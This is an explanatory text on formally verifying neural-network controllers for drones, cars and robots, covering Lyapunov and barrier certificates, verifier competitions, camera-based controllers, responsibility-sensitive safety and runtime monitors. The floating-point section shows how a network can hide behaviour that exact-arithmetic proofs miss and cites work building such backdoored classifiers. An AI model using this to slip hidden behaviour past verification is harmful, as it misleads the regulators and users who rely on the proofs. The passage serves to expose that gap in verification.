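A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, assigns each state a number V(x) that behaves like energy. A ball in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, and one can conclude this without calculating its path. Suppose a closed loop moves from x to g(x) in one step and should settle at a target x\*. As Li and colleagues state the conditions, V must satisfy

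V(x\*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 at every other state,

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. V then loses at least the fraction κ of its value at each step, so it shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the target.

For the cart that halves its distance to the mark, V(x) = x² works. The next position is 0.5x, so V drops from x² to 0.25x² at each step. The cart therefore converges to the mark from any starting position, whereas the earlier proof for this cart covered only four steps.

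Now let a disturbance push the cart by up to 0.1 metres at each step. It can no longer settle exactly on the mark, but once it is within 0.2 metres it stays there, because its next distance is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. Li and colleagues give a general condition for such cases. If

V(g(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w)

and ψ(w) never exceeds ν, then a state with V(x) ≤ ρ stays in that set for any ρ of at least ν/κ, provided that the condition holds throughout the set. For the cart, (0.5x + w)² is at most 0.5x² + 2w². That gives κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.02, so ρ can be as small as 0.04, which is again a distance of 0.2 metres.

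The plant may also be uncertain. If the motor's gain is b instead of 1, the next position is (1 − 0.5b)x, and the cart converges only if b lies between 0 and 4, so it ran away when the gain was 5. An engineer who knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can still use V(x) = x². The factor 1 − 0.5b is at most 0.75 in that range, so V falls by at least 43.75 per cent at each step, even if b changes between steps. A certificate covers every value in such a range, whereas MAVLab's domain randomisation only sampled some of them.

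### Barrier functions

A barrier function h proves that the machine stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. The function must be zero or positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and no allowed disturbance may take the state from h(x) ≥ 0 to h(x) < 0 in one step. The state therefore always satisfies h(x) ≥ 0 and is never unsafe.

Suppose the cart starts within 1 metre of the mark and must never stray more than 2 metres from it. With h(x) = 1 − x², every starting state has h ≥ 0 and every unsafe state has h below −3. A cart that is within 1 metre of the mark and is pushed by up to 0.1 metres lands within 0.6 metres of it, where h is at least 0.64. The cart therefore never gets more than 1 metre away.

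In continuous time there is no next step, so the condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x), with α > 0.

A machine may approach danger quickly when it is far away, but it must approach more slowly as h nears zero. A Lyapunov function can also serve as a barrier if the set V(x) ≤ ρ contains every starting state and no unsafe states.

### The region of attraction

Most real machines converge only from some starting states, because their motors have limited power. Those states form the region of attraction. Imagine the cart on top of a hill that pushes it away from the mark, with a motor that can move it by at most 0.5 metres per step:

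x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), with u(t) between −0.5 and 0.5.

The controller sets u = −x within half a metre of the mark and otherwise pushes back with maximum force. From 0.8 metres the cart moves to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.325 metres, and then halves its distance from the mark at each step. From 1.1 metres it moves to 1.15 and then 1.225 metres, and keeps moving away. The region of attraction is all positions less than 1 metre from the mark.

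V(x) = x² certifies most of this region. If V has to fall by at least 19 per cent per step (κ = 0.19), the condition holds up to 0.83 metres. A smaller κ would bring the certified region closer to the true one. Every state in a certified region converges, but the region may leave out many other states that also converge.

With several state variables, the shape of the region matters too. The region has to exclude states near the edge of the allowed positions where the vehicle is moving outwards too fast for any controller to stop it in time. A box of positions and velocities includes such states, so the region needs a slanted or curved boundary. The set where V(x) < ρ can have this shape.

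### How a verifier checks the conditions

α,β-CROWN computes its bounds over boxes, so it cannot work directly on a curved region. Li and colleagues therefore surround the region with a box and rewrite the requirement so that it applies to every state in the box:

[ V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in the box ] or V(x) ≥ ρ.

The last part exempts states outside the certified region. Without it, the proof would fail if V rose anywhere in the box, even if the region itself were sound. The program treats the controller, the plant and V as one function, so its bounds account for how the three depend on each other.

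For the cart on the hill, the box runs from −1.2 to 1.2 and ρ = 0.64, which corresponds to a distance of 0.8 metres. V rises near the ends of the box, so no single bound works for the whole box, and the program repeatedly cuts it in half. The piece from 0.9 to 1.2 passes because V is at least 0.81 there, which is above ρ, and the piece from 0.6 to 0.75 passes because V falls fast enough. The piece between them contains states of both kinds, but cutting it at 0.825 separates them well enough for each half to pass.

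Verification is difficult at the target, where V and its decrease are both zero, because even a slightly loose bound makes the result inconclusive. Verifiers therefore allow a tiny tolerance or exclude a small region around the target. In the second case, the proof shows that the machine gets very close to the target, which is usually all an engineer needs.

A verifier can treat an uncertain gain or a disturbance as an additional input and split its range in the same way. Each one adds a dimension to the box, so the number of pieces can grow quickly.

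### Training the controller and the certificate together

x² was an obvious choice of V for the cart. For a drone, researchers usually make V a neural network as well and train it alongside the controller. They begin by sampling states and penalising every sample at which V is not positive or does not fall. The resulting candidate satisfies the conditions at the samples but may violate them elsewhere.

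In counterexample-guided synthesis, a verifier then searches for a violation. If it finds one, the loop adds that state to the training data and resumes training. Suppose the candidate for the cart on the hill is V(x) = x², with a claimed region of 1.2 metres. The search might return x = 1.1, from which the cart moves away to 1.15. The motor is too weak for retraining to fix this, so the claimed region has to shrink. In other cases, a different command or V removes the violation. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain, or when time runs out.

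Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this approach. It usually needs a carefully chosen starting point, and the networks it produces may be hard to verify even when they are correct. Certified training addresses the second by using the verifier's own bounds during training. The program divides the box into pieces and computes, for each piece i, a guaranteed lower bound m(i) on the margin by which the condition holds. Training minimises

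the average over all pieces of max(0, −m(i)).

Once the condition is proved on a piece, that piece adds nothing to this penalty. Unproved pieces are cut into smaller ones. The bound calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights of both networks to improve the bounds. This favours controllers that are easy to bound as well as correct.

This research usually uses a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. Its state has six numbers: two for position, one for tilt, and their rates of change. Li and colleagues report that certified training produced a quadrotor controller that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples, but they do not compare how well the two fly.

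### What the verification competition tests

The planar quadrotor also appears in a yearly competition for network verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One set of problems contains a quadrotor controller and a Lyapunov function produced by certified training. In each problem, the tools must prove the Lyapunov condition on a randomly selected ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

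This benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, which removes the sines and cosines that some verifiers handle badly, so a proof covers only the learned model. Near the target, the real equations could violate the condition even if the model were very accurate, because the required fall in V shrinks to zero there and any fixed model error eventually exceeds it. Treating the error as a disturbance gives a weaker guarantee, that the drone stays close to the target.

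Another set of problems, cersyve, concerns permanent safety. It contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has two networks, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, and each network combines the certificate with the plant, the controller and the safety limits. The tools must determine whether the certified set lies within those limits and whether the state can ever leave that set. They must check the whole bounded state space, while most other problems in the competition concern small regions around chosen inputs.

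α,β-CROWN won the competition overall, with 3,164 problems solved in the main track. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or left out a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate, an unfinished tool, 955 times. A program that implements a sound method can thus still contain bugs. Certificates offer some protection, because V is a finite object that a developer can hand over and an inspector can check with a different program.

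### Dividing the certificate into flat pieces

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes the check easier by using a ReLU network for V. The network's graph consists of flat pieces, and the program lists them all. On each piece, V is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners settles whether V is positive. The slope of V is constant on each piece, so the rate at which V changes depends only on that slope and the equations of motion, and the program no longer has to bound two complicated functions at once.

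Hyperlyve searches for V by the counterexample method but does not change the controller. The table shows the average time Hyperlyve and three other tools took to find and prove a Lyapunov function, with a one-hour limit. The last of the other three uses α,β-CROWN.

| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum with network controller | 2 | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
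| Lorenz equations, no controller | 3 | over 1 h | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
| Two-joint arm with network controller | 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | no usable proof | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model, no controller | 10 | over 1 h | not run | not run | 77 s |

The result with ten state variables is about an infection spreading through a network and involves no neural controller. The arm is more relevant to vehicles. Its controller has four layers of 64 units. In the test region, each joint is within 22.5 degrees of its resting angle and turns at no more than 22.5 degrees per second. Finding the certificate took 53 minutes on a 64-core processor.

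The last fault in a nearly correct certificate can be hard to find, as one candidate for the arm shows. Early in training, Hyperlyve found violations in 545 pieces. By a later round, only one such piece was left. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN needed 53 minutes, and Vibecheck, the competition's second-placed tool, ran out of time after an hour. A developer who tested this candidate only at random states could easily have declared it valid.

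Yarbrough and colleagues state that Hyperlyve certifies the whole box of states the user specifies, and that this region is usually much larger than the ones other methods find. The tests they describe do not establish this, because they show that V is positive and falls everywhere in the box (apart from a hole with a radius of one millionth at the target), but not that the state stays in the box. For example, an arm at its largest allowed angle that is still turning outwards leaves the box immediately, and V gives no information about what happens next.

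Another of their test systems makes the gap easy to calculate. Its equations are

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂,

and the box runs from −10 to 10 in both variables. From the corner where both equal 10, x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it falls. The system does converge in the end, as other mathematicians had already proved, but a function checked only inside the box cannot show it. What the check does secure is the largest set of the form V(x) < ρ that fits inside the box. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring in addition that the state cannot leave through the sides of the box.

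### Certifying a controller that already exists

Joint training is of little use to a regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer and has no right to change it. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) address this situation in *Toward AI Trustworthiness* by looking for a forward-invariant set, which the state never leaves once inside. If the set contains no unsafe state, every run that starts in it stays safe permanently.

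α,β-CROWN can check a box for this property by proving that one step maps the box into itself. As with positions and velocities, however, the sets that a machine stays in are seldom boxes. Song and colleagues train a second network that bends the coordinates of the state space and can be reversed exactly. They fix a box in the new coordinates and adjust the bending until the box appears to map into itself, and then ask the verifier for a proof. The reversed transformation turns the box into a curved set of real states.

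The method found such a set for all 45 test systems, while a method adapted for comparison found none. This is weak evidence that the first method is better, because the other normally adjusts the controller and here could not. The size of the set also matters as much as its existence. A valid certificate that a drone will stay safe forever is useless if it covers only starts within a centimetre of a perfect hover.

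#### Repair guided by a failed proof

Some controllers fail verification because they really are unsafe. Blocking commands that lead directly to an unsafe state is often not enough, because an earlier command has already made that state unavoidable. A car already going too fast to stop before an obstacle has no safe command left. Retraining can correct the earlier mistake but may introduce new ones.

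Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a failed safety proof to find where to repair the controller. Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. It follows the reachable states forward until some are about to become unsafe, then searches for another command that keeps them safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for a command that keeps them safe for two steps, then back another step for three, and so on until it finds a repair or reaches the starting states.

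Fixing two failures may require different commands in the same cell, so the method has to find changes that satisfy all the requirements together. It then resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect. The controller behaves as before outside the changed cells.

If every state reachable at one step lies within the set from the step before, later steps cannot reach any new states, so a system shown to be safe up to that point is safe permanently. The cart with pushes of 0.1 metres meets this condition at the first step, because it starts within 1 metre and lands within 0.6 metres.

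Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that any repair it returns is valid for the modelled plant. It may stop without finding a repair, because over-approximating the reachable states can make a safe command look dangerous. They repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks: cruise control, docking and driving a car. The repairs can be exact and local because these controllers are built from small lookup tables, which a chip can run directly and whose cells can be edited separately. In an ordinary network, each weight affects many states.

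### Is verifiability a reasonable design requirement?

The certified controllers are small and control systems with few state variables, and their developers trained many of them to be provable. The pendulum has two state variables, the arm four and the planar quadrotor six, while a real quadcopter has at least 12. Even the arm's controller, which Hyperlyve received already trained, came from a training method that uses another kind of certificate. A proof about such a controller is weak evidence that anyone could certify M16, which MAVLab trained only to fly fast and survive.

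The usual reply is that engineers can make verifiability a requirement before training begins. MonoRace shows that a small network can be enough, and robust training made one of the robot controllers in the closed-loop competition far quicker to verify. Customers and regulators can get these benefits only if they ask for the proof early, because if they wait until after training, nobody may be able to supply it.

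It is less clear how much the requirement reduces performance. Kresse and colleagues report that controllers built from lookup tables perform about as well as ordinary networks on difficult simulated tasks, which suggests that a design can be easier to analyse without losing much performance. In image recognition, however, Ladner and colleagues list the accuracy of two networks of the same design, both trained to resist small changes to every pixel. The one trained for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 84 per cent of ordinary images correctly, while the one trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified 57 per cent correctly. These figures show that a stronger guarantee can come with much lower accuracy, but they do not predict how much slower a certified drone would fly, because an image classifier is not part of a feedback loop.

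Racing also needs a different kind of certificate, because a racing drone has no resting point to converge to. Li and colleagues describe a more suitable one, called a contraction metric. It proves that any two nearby runs get closer together at each step, under a suitable measure of distance, so a drone knocked off its path returns to it. The verifier has to check each state together with a small displacement from it, which doubles the number of inputs. A quadcopter with 12 state variables therefore needs 24 inputs, compared with the planar quadrotor's six state variables.

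A certificate has a practical advantage for teams that keep changing their controllers, as MAVLab did between heats. Any change to the weights invalidates the proof, but the old certificate may still work for the new controller. For the two-joint arm, finding a certificate took 53 minutes, while checking a finished one took 143 seconds. After each small update, a developer could therefore check the old certificate first and search for a new one only if the check fails.

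## What a proof leaves out: camera images, incomplete specifications and computer arithmetic

Almost every controller in the proofs so far receives the machine's state as numbers. In a car with a camera, the controller receives an image, and no equation gives the image the camera will take in a given state. A proof also covers only the requirements someone has written down, and most proofs treat the controller's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers.

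### Networks that stand in for the camera

With a camera in the loop, the command becomes

u(t) = π(h(x(t), z(t))),

where h is the camera and z is everything besides the state that affects the picture, such as lighting and weather. A verifier needs bounds on h. Much of the research on image networks avoids h by letting every pixel vary by a small amount and proving that the output stays the same. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. Pixel limits wide enough to allow for that would be too loose to prove anything.

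In 2022 Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a neural network, using the taxiing aircraft with a wing camera that Chakraborty and Bansal also studied. The network was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from its training images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the GAN took as input the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two random numbers, and was trained on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. Together, the GAN and the controller form one larger network from state to command, whose outputs ordinary verifiers can bound. To make this practical, Katz and colleagues compressed the GAN into a smaller network, and they checked 128 × 128 cells of starting states.

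The resulting guarantee is relative to the learned substitute. It covers every image the GAN can produce, and the real camera may take others.

A harder test uses a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second using that estimate and the car's true speed. The car starts up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 metres per second, and the test divides these starting states into 10,000 cells. Feiyang Cai and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, using a GAN to generate the camera images. Akinwande and colleagues then combined random simulation with forward and backward reachability, and tried their own substitute for the camera.

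| Substitute for the camera | Verification by | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The search found failures in about 35 per cent of the cells, and most of these failures would occur with any controller. Full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop, or 57 metres from 30 metres per second. In about 32 per cent of the starting region, the obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance.

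The approach in the second row of the table gives an answer for every cell, but the answers concern the GAN's images of the road, which are poor. On an index of structural similarity where identical images score 1, they scored 0.449 against fresh frames from the driving simulator. Their average brightness was roughly right, but they lost the structure of the scene.

#### World models

Akinwande and colleagues' own substitute is a world model, here a network that draws the scene from the state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting. It scored 0.713 on grey images and 0.823 on colour ones, where the corresponding GAN scored 0.489, and it was at least 14 times smaller than the GANs. Each of its extra inputs has a stated range and, unlike the GAN's random numbers, a physical meaning, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last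 row are ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

The less capable design was again easier to verify. Within a fixed limit of ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network, a conventional design for images, estimating distance. It proved ten safe with a larger attention-based network, a type common in recent AI systems. The larger network's distance errors averaged 17 centimetres, compared with 38 centimetres for the convolutional network.

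Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the variation by using a world model that draws only one picture for each state. Its training puts most weight on the pixels that influence the controller. On a braking car and three standard control exercises, the computed range for the score that measures how well a run meets its requirement was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. They also split the state variable that changes the controller's commands most. For a cart that balances a pole, this cut the undecided share of the starting states from 22 to 8 per cent.

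Part of that gain comes from leaving out variation in the images. A model with one picture per state doesn't represent changes in light or weather, so a proof based on it doesn't cover them. Both world models were also trained on simulated frames. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they measured their model's resemblance to the camera it replaces only by experiment, and that no formal guarantee connects the two.

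### Bounds that need no learned picture

In simple scenes, geometry can replace the learned model. For example, if a camera sees a bright dot one pixel wide at a position x between pixel 0 and pixel 1, then pixel 0 has brightness 1 − x and pixel 1 has brightness x. If x lies between 0.2 and 0.4, treating the pixels separately would allow brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.4 in the same image, which can never occur. Keeping x in both formulas rules out that image, just as linear bounds kept the link between the cart's position and its command.

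Estornell and colleagues apply this idea to whole scenes. They split the image into parts, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and describe how each part shifts and rotates as the state changes. They then compute linear bounds for every pixel and recombine the parts. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding one step's observations took 4 seconds for a single pendulum, 17 for a cart with a pole and 26 for the double pendulum. The computed sets of states stayed useful for several steps.

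This guarantee holds without exception for the scene as described, and it does not rely on a learned model of the camera images. But the scene must consist of known parts that move in known ways. A pendulum on a plain background meets this requirement, and racing gates in a hall might. A street with trees, puddles and people in unfamiliar clothes does not, because there is no complete list of its parts and how they move.

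#### Assuming a limit on the error

Another approach leaves out the image and bounds the error in the state estimate computed from it. The controller receives x + e instead of the true state x, and the verifier lets the error e take its worst value within set limits at every moment. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) did this for the taxiing aircraft. They measured the vision network's errors on simulated runway images and chose limits that contained a given share of them. With limits covering 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, they verified that an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead stays on the runway for 20 seconds. At 99.7 per cent the verification failed, though it still succeeded with other steering settings.

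The guarantee is absolute if the errors stay within the limits, apart from the approximation in solving the equations on a grid. The limits come from test images. If the aircraft took one image a second and large errors occurred at random, about one 20-second run in 16 would include an error outside the limits. A single bad image might do no harm, but large errors can cluster. In Chakraborty and Bansal's study of the same task, the network mistook a marking at the runway's edge for the centreline, so an aircraft near that marking would get one bad estimate after another.

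Worst-case analysis still finds unsafe states that sampling misses. Lin and colleagues also studied a rover that navigates in the dark, with a position estimate that becomes less certain until the rover switches on its headlights. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on their grid, and these runs missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case calculation identified. They then used the calculation to work out how long the rover could safely drive with its lights off.

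#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the assumed limit with one that has a stated probability. An engineer records the largest estimation error in each of N runs and sorts these errors by size. If the next run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the order. With probability at least 1 − α, it is therefore no larger than the error at position

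(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, the limit is the 1,426th smallest value. The engineer gives this limit to a reachability tool, and the computed sets then contain at least 95 per cent of future runs.

A cruder version sets a separate limit for each time step and divides the permitted 5 per cent among them. Over 90 steps, each would get 0.056 per cent, and the formula would need at least 1,799 runs to give any limit. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the allowance among regions of the state space, because errors often depend on where the machine is.

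They tested this on the car that must rock its way out of a valley, with a network that read its position from deliberately blurred images. With seven regions, the computed ranges of positions were about a fifth narrower in total than those of the best earlier method, which varies the limit over time. The calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. In 2,000 new runs, the errors stayed within the limits 95.2 per cent of the time.

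A 95 per cent guarantee leaves one run in 20 uncovered, which is far too many for a car. Lowering α to one in a million would take at least 999,999 recorded runs, so conformal prediction, like testing, needs a very large number of runs to deal with rare failures. The method does let engineers combine recorded vision errors with a proof about the rest of the loop. But error limits from blurred images cover only that kind of blur, not low sun or a cracked lens.

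### Requirements that nobody can finish writing

Flying through a racing gate is easy to specify. If the opening is a 1.5-metre square and no part of the drone is more than r metres from its centre, the drone's centre must cross the plane of the gate within 0.75 − r metres of the middle of the opening, both horizontally and vertically. Driving safely in a city can't be translated into a precise condition like this.

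Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), point out that perception tasks are hard to specify formally. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. The paper recommends specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, for example that a car keeps a minimum distance from every object. The requirement then doesn't mention pixels, but a proof must still deal with them.

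Other requirements involve judgement or conflict with one another. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. Moving out of the way of priority vehicles is normally sensible, but Waymo's faulty release followed that rule and drove its cars past stopped school buses. Proving that the cars always cleared the way would not have prevented this. Because a car parked off the road satisfies any list of things a car must never do, a specification also has to state what the car should do.

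#### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The best-known attempt to turn careful driving into mathematics is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its central formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

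or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time ρ if it is still accelerating at the maximum rate a. The third is its stopping distance if it then brakes at a rate of at least b. The last is the stopping distance of the front car if it brakes as hard as the model allows, at rate B.

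Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 79 metres. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 39 metres. The cruise-control problem in the closed-loop competition uses a rule that requires 52 metres at this speed. Which figure is right depends on tyres, weather and how much road space people will give up for safety, so mathematics does not settle it.

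The proof shows by induction that a car that keeps the safe gap, and brakes as prescribed whenever the gap becomes too small, will never run into the car ahead. RSS adds similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with limited visibility. There are no collisions if all road users follow the rules. When others break them, a car that follows them can still be in a crash, for example if another driver hits it from behind after it has stopped, but it is not to blame under the model's definition.

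The guarantee holds only if other road users behave within assumed limits. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the last term of the formula disappears and the required gap grows from 79 to 135 metres. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should consider, but does not set values for them. The formula also takes the true gap and speeds as inputs, so any error in the car's perception of them affects the result.

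*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that slopes, bends and changes in grip complicate the guarantee, especially if conditions change while a car is braking. It also extends the formula, which compares only the places where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a lorry travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s². A car behind it, travelling at 25 m/s, holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 9 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 7.2 metres, but the car gains 10.2 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so it hits the lorry while both are still moving. The induction is valid only when the vehicles are closest after both have stopped.

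RSS is not meant to specify everything a driver must do. A car can keep every safe distance RSS requires and still pass a school bus whose stop arm is out or drive into a flooded lane. The RSS rules can constrain the output of any planner, learned or not, so they are more useful as a check during operation than as a complete definition of safe driving.

### Rounded numbers

Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 64-bit format, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can store and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Adding the same numbers in the order (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

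*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this example to distinguish soundness in exact arithmetic from soundness for the deployed network. Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so they correctly bound what the network would output in exact arithmetic. But the deployed network rounds its results, and parallel hardware may even change the order of additions from one run to the next.

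The cart that halves its distance to a mark shows how someone could exploit the difference. Let the network also compute s = (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, and change its command to

u = −0.5x + 2(1 − s).

In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the extra term vanishes and the old proof that the cart converges to the mark still holds. On a computer that adds in the order shown, s is 0 and the cart settles 4 metres from the mark. Tests on a computer that uses the other order would not reveal the fault. Szász and colleagues built image classifiers with similar hidden behaviour, triggered by the order or precision of the arithmetic, and found that all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

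Earlier work had already made verifiers give wrong answers without changing the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took an existing network and a verifier that is supposed to decide every case, then searched efficiently for inputs that contradict the verifier's claims. They found such inputs because the verifier did not model floating-point arithmetic accurately. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues got wrong answers from the same verifier by exploiting numerical errors in the optimisation program it relies on.

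#### The competition's new rule

The organisers of the verification competition faced the same problem when tools disagreed. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the question being verified. Suppose the specification requires the cart to be within 0.5 metres of the mark after one step from any start within 1 metre, and the cart meets it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could still submit a start at 1.0001 metres, which leads to 0.50005 metres, as a counterexample. The competition would then accept the refutation even though another tool had a valid proof.

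In 2026 the organisers required the input in a submitted counterexample to meet the specification exactly. They ran the network on that input in one fixed software environment and checked the output. If the output violated the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample counted, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost 150 points. A correct answer earned 10. If the output violated the requirement only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample got full points, but the result did not count against another tool's claimed proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds.

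The competition also includes problems with known answers. One set encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half with a solution and half without. Another contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such checks would catch mistakes in a tool's reasoning, but a proof about exact arithmetic would still not cover the network when it runs with rounded numbers.

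For an honest developer, arithmetic is probably the smallest of the three gaps. Rounding to 32-bit precision changes a number by at most about six parts in 100 million, so in a small network without extreme weights, the accumulated rounding errors are usually far smaller than the errors in any drone model, and the developer can treat them as a small extra disturbance. Interval arithmetic can rigorously bound the deployed output if it uses the same number format and order of operations as the controller's chip. Fixed-point arithmetic can also keep rounding within known limits. Rounding is more dangerous for a regulator or customer who receives a finished network from a dishonest supplier.

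### The dispute over what proofs are worth

Doubts about how much a proof can establish predate learned controllers. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith recalled that an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 after its radar picked up the rising Moon. He argued that a proof can show that a program agrees with a model of the world, but not that the model agrees with the world. James Fetzer made a related argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), that mathematics can settle facts about an abstract program, while the behaviour of a physical machine remains an empirical question. Andrew Dickson renewed the objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He expects verification to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

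A verifier can account for a sensor problem only after an engineer puts it in the model. On the MonoRace drone, the accelerometer went past its limit and camera cables picked up interference. The lidar on Ivanov's racing car returned readings that the proof's model did not contain.

One reply is that a proof has to state its assumptions, so others can examine them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues take this view in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes that every guarantee should have three separate parts: a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. An inspector can then dispute the braking rate in RSS or the range of lighting in a world model, whereas a successful test drive leaves such conditions unstated. This reply is sound only for assumptions that someone knows about. The assumption that the camera cable picks up no interference, for example, is unlikely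 to be listed until a cable has failed.

A second reply is that a proof can be worth having even if it doesn't cover everything. *Lightweight Formal Methods* (Jackson and Wing, 1996) argues for analysing selected parts and properties of a system instead of trying to verify all of it. Conventional software offers good evidence for this. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes using randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and reports more than 325 bugs. The tests found some errors in the unverified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but after about six processor-years they had found no wrong translation by the parts that the proof covered.

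*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, some serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. They occurred even though a compiler or a server is much easier to verify than a car. Its model is the exact definition of a programming language, while a car's model has to estimate tyres and weather. A testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues aimed at the stated assumptions could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

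## Runtime monitors and approval rules: how learned controllers are accepted without a full proof

A developer who cannot prove that a network is safe can place a simpler component, called a runtime monitor, between the network and the motors. The monitor checks each command or plan and switches control to a fallback when the check fails. The proof then only has to cover the monitor, the fallback and the machine, so the network can be any size and retraining it does not invalidate the proof.

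### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known design of this kind, Simplex, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally operates the machine, and a switch can transfer control between it and a simple, well-understood backup. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

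The cart on a hill, x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) with u between −0.5 and 0.5, shows how the switch works. Its earlier controller, which recovers from anywhere less than 1 metre from the mark, becomes the backup, and an arbitrary network proposes the command. The switch calculates where the cart would be one step later and accepts the proposal only if

|1.5x + u| ≤ 0.8.

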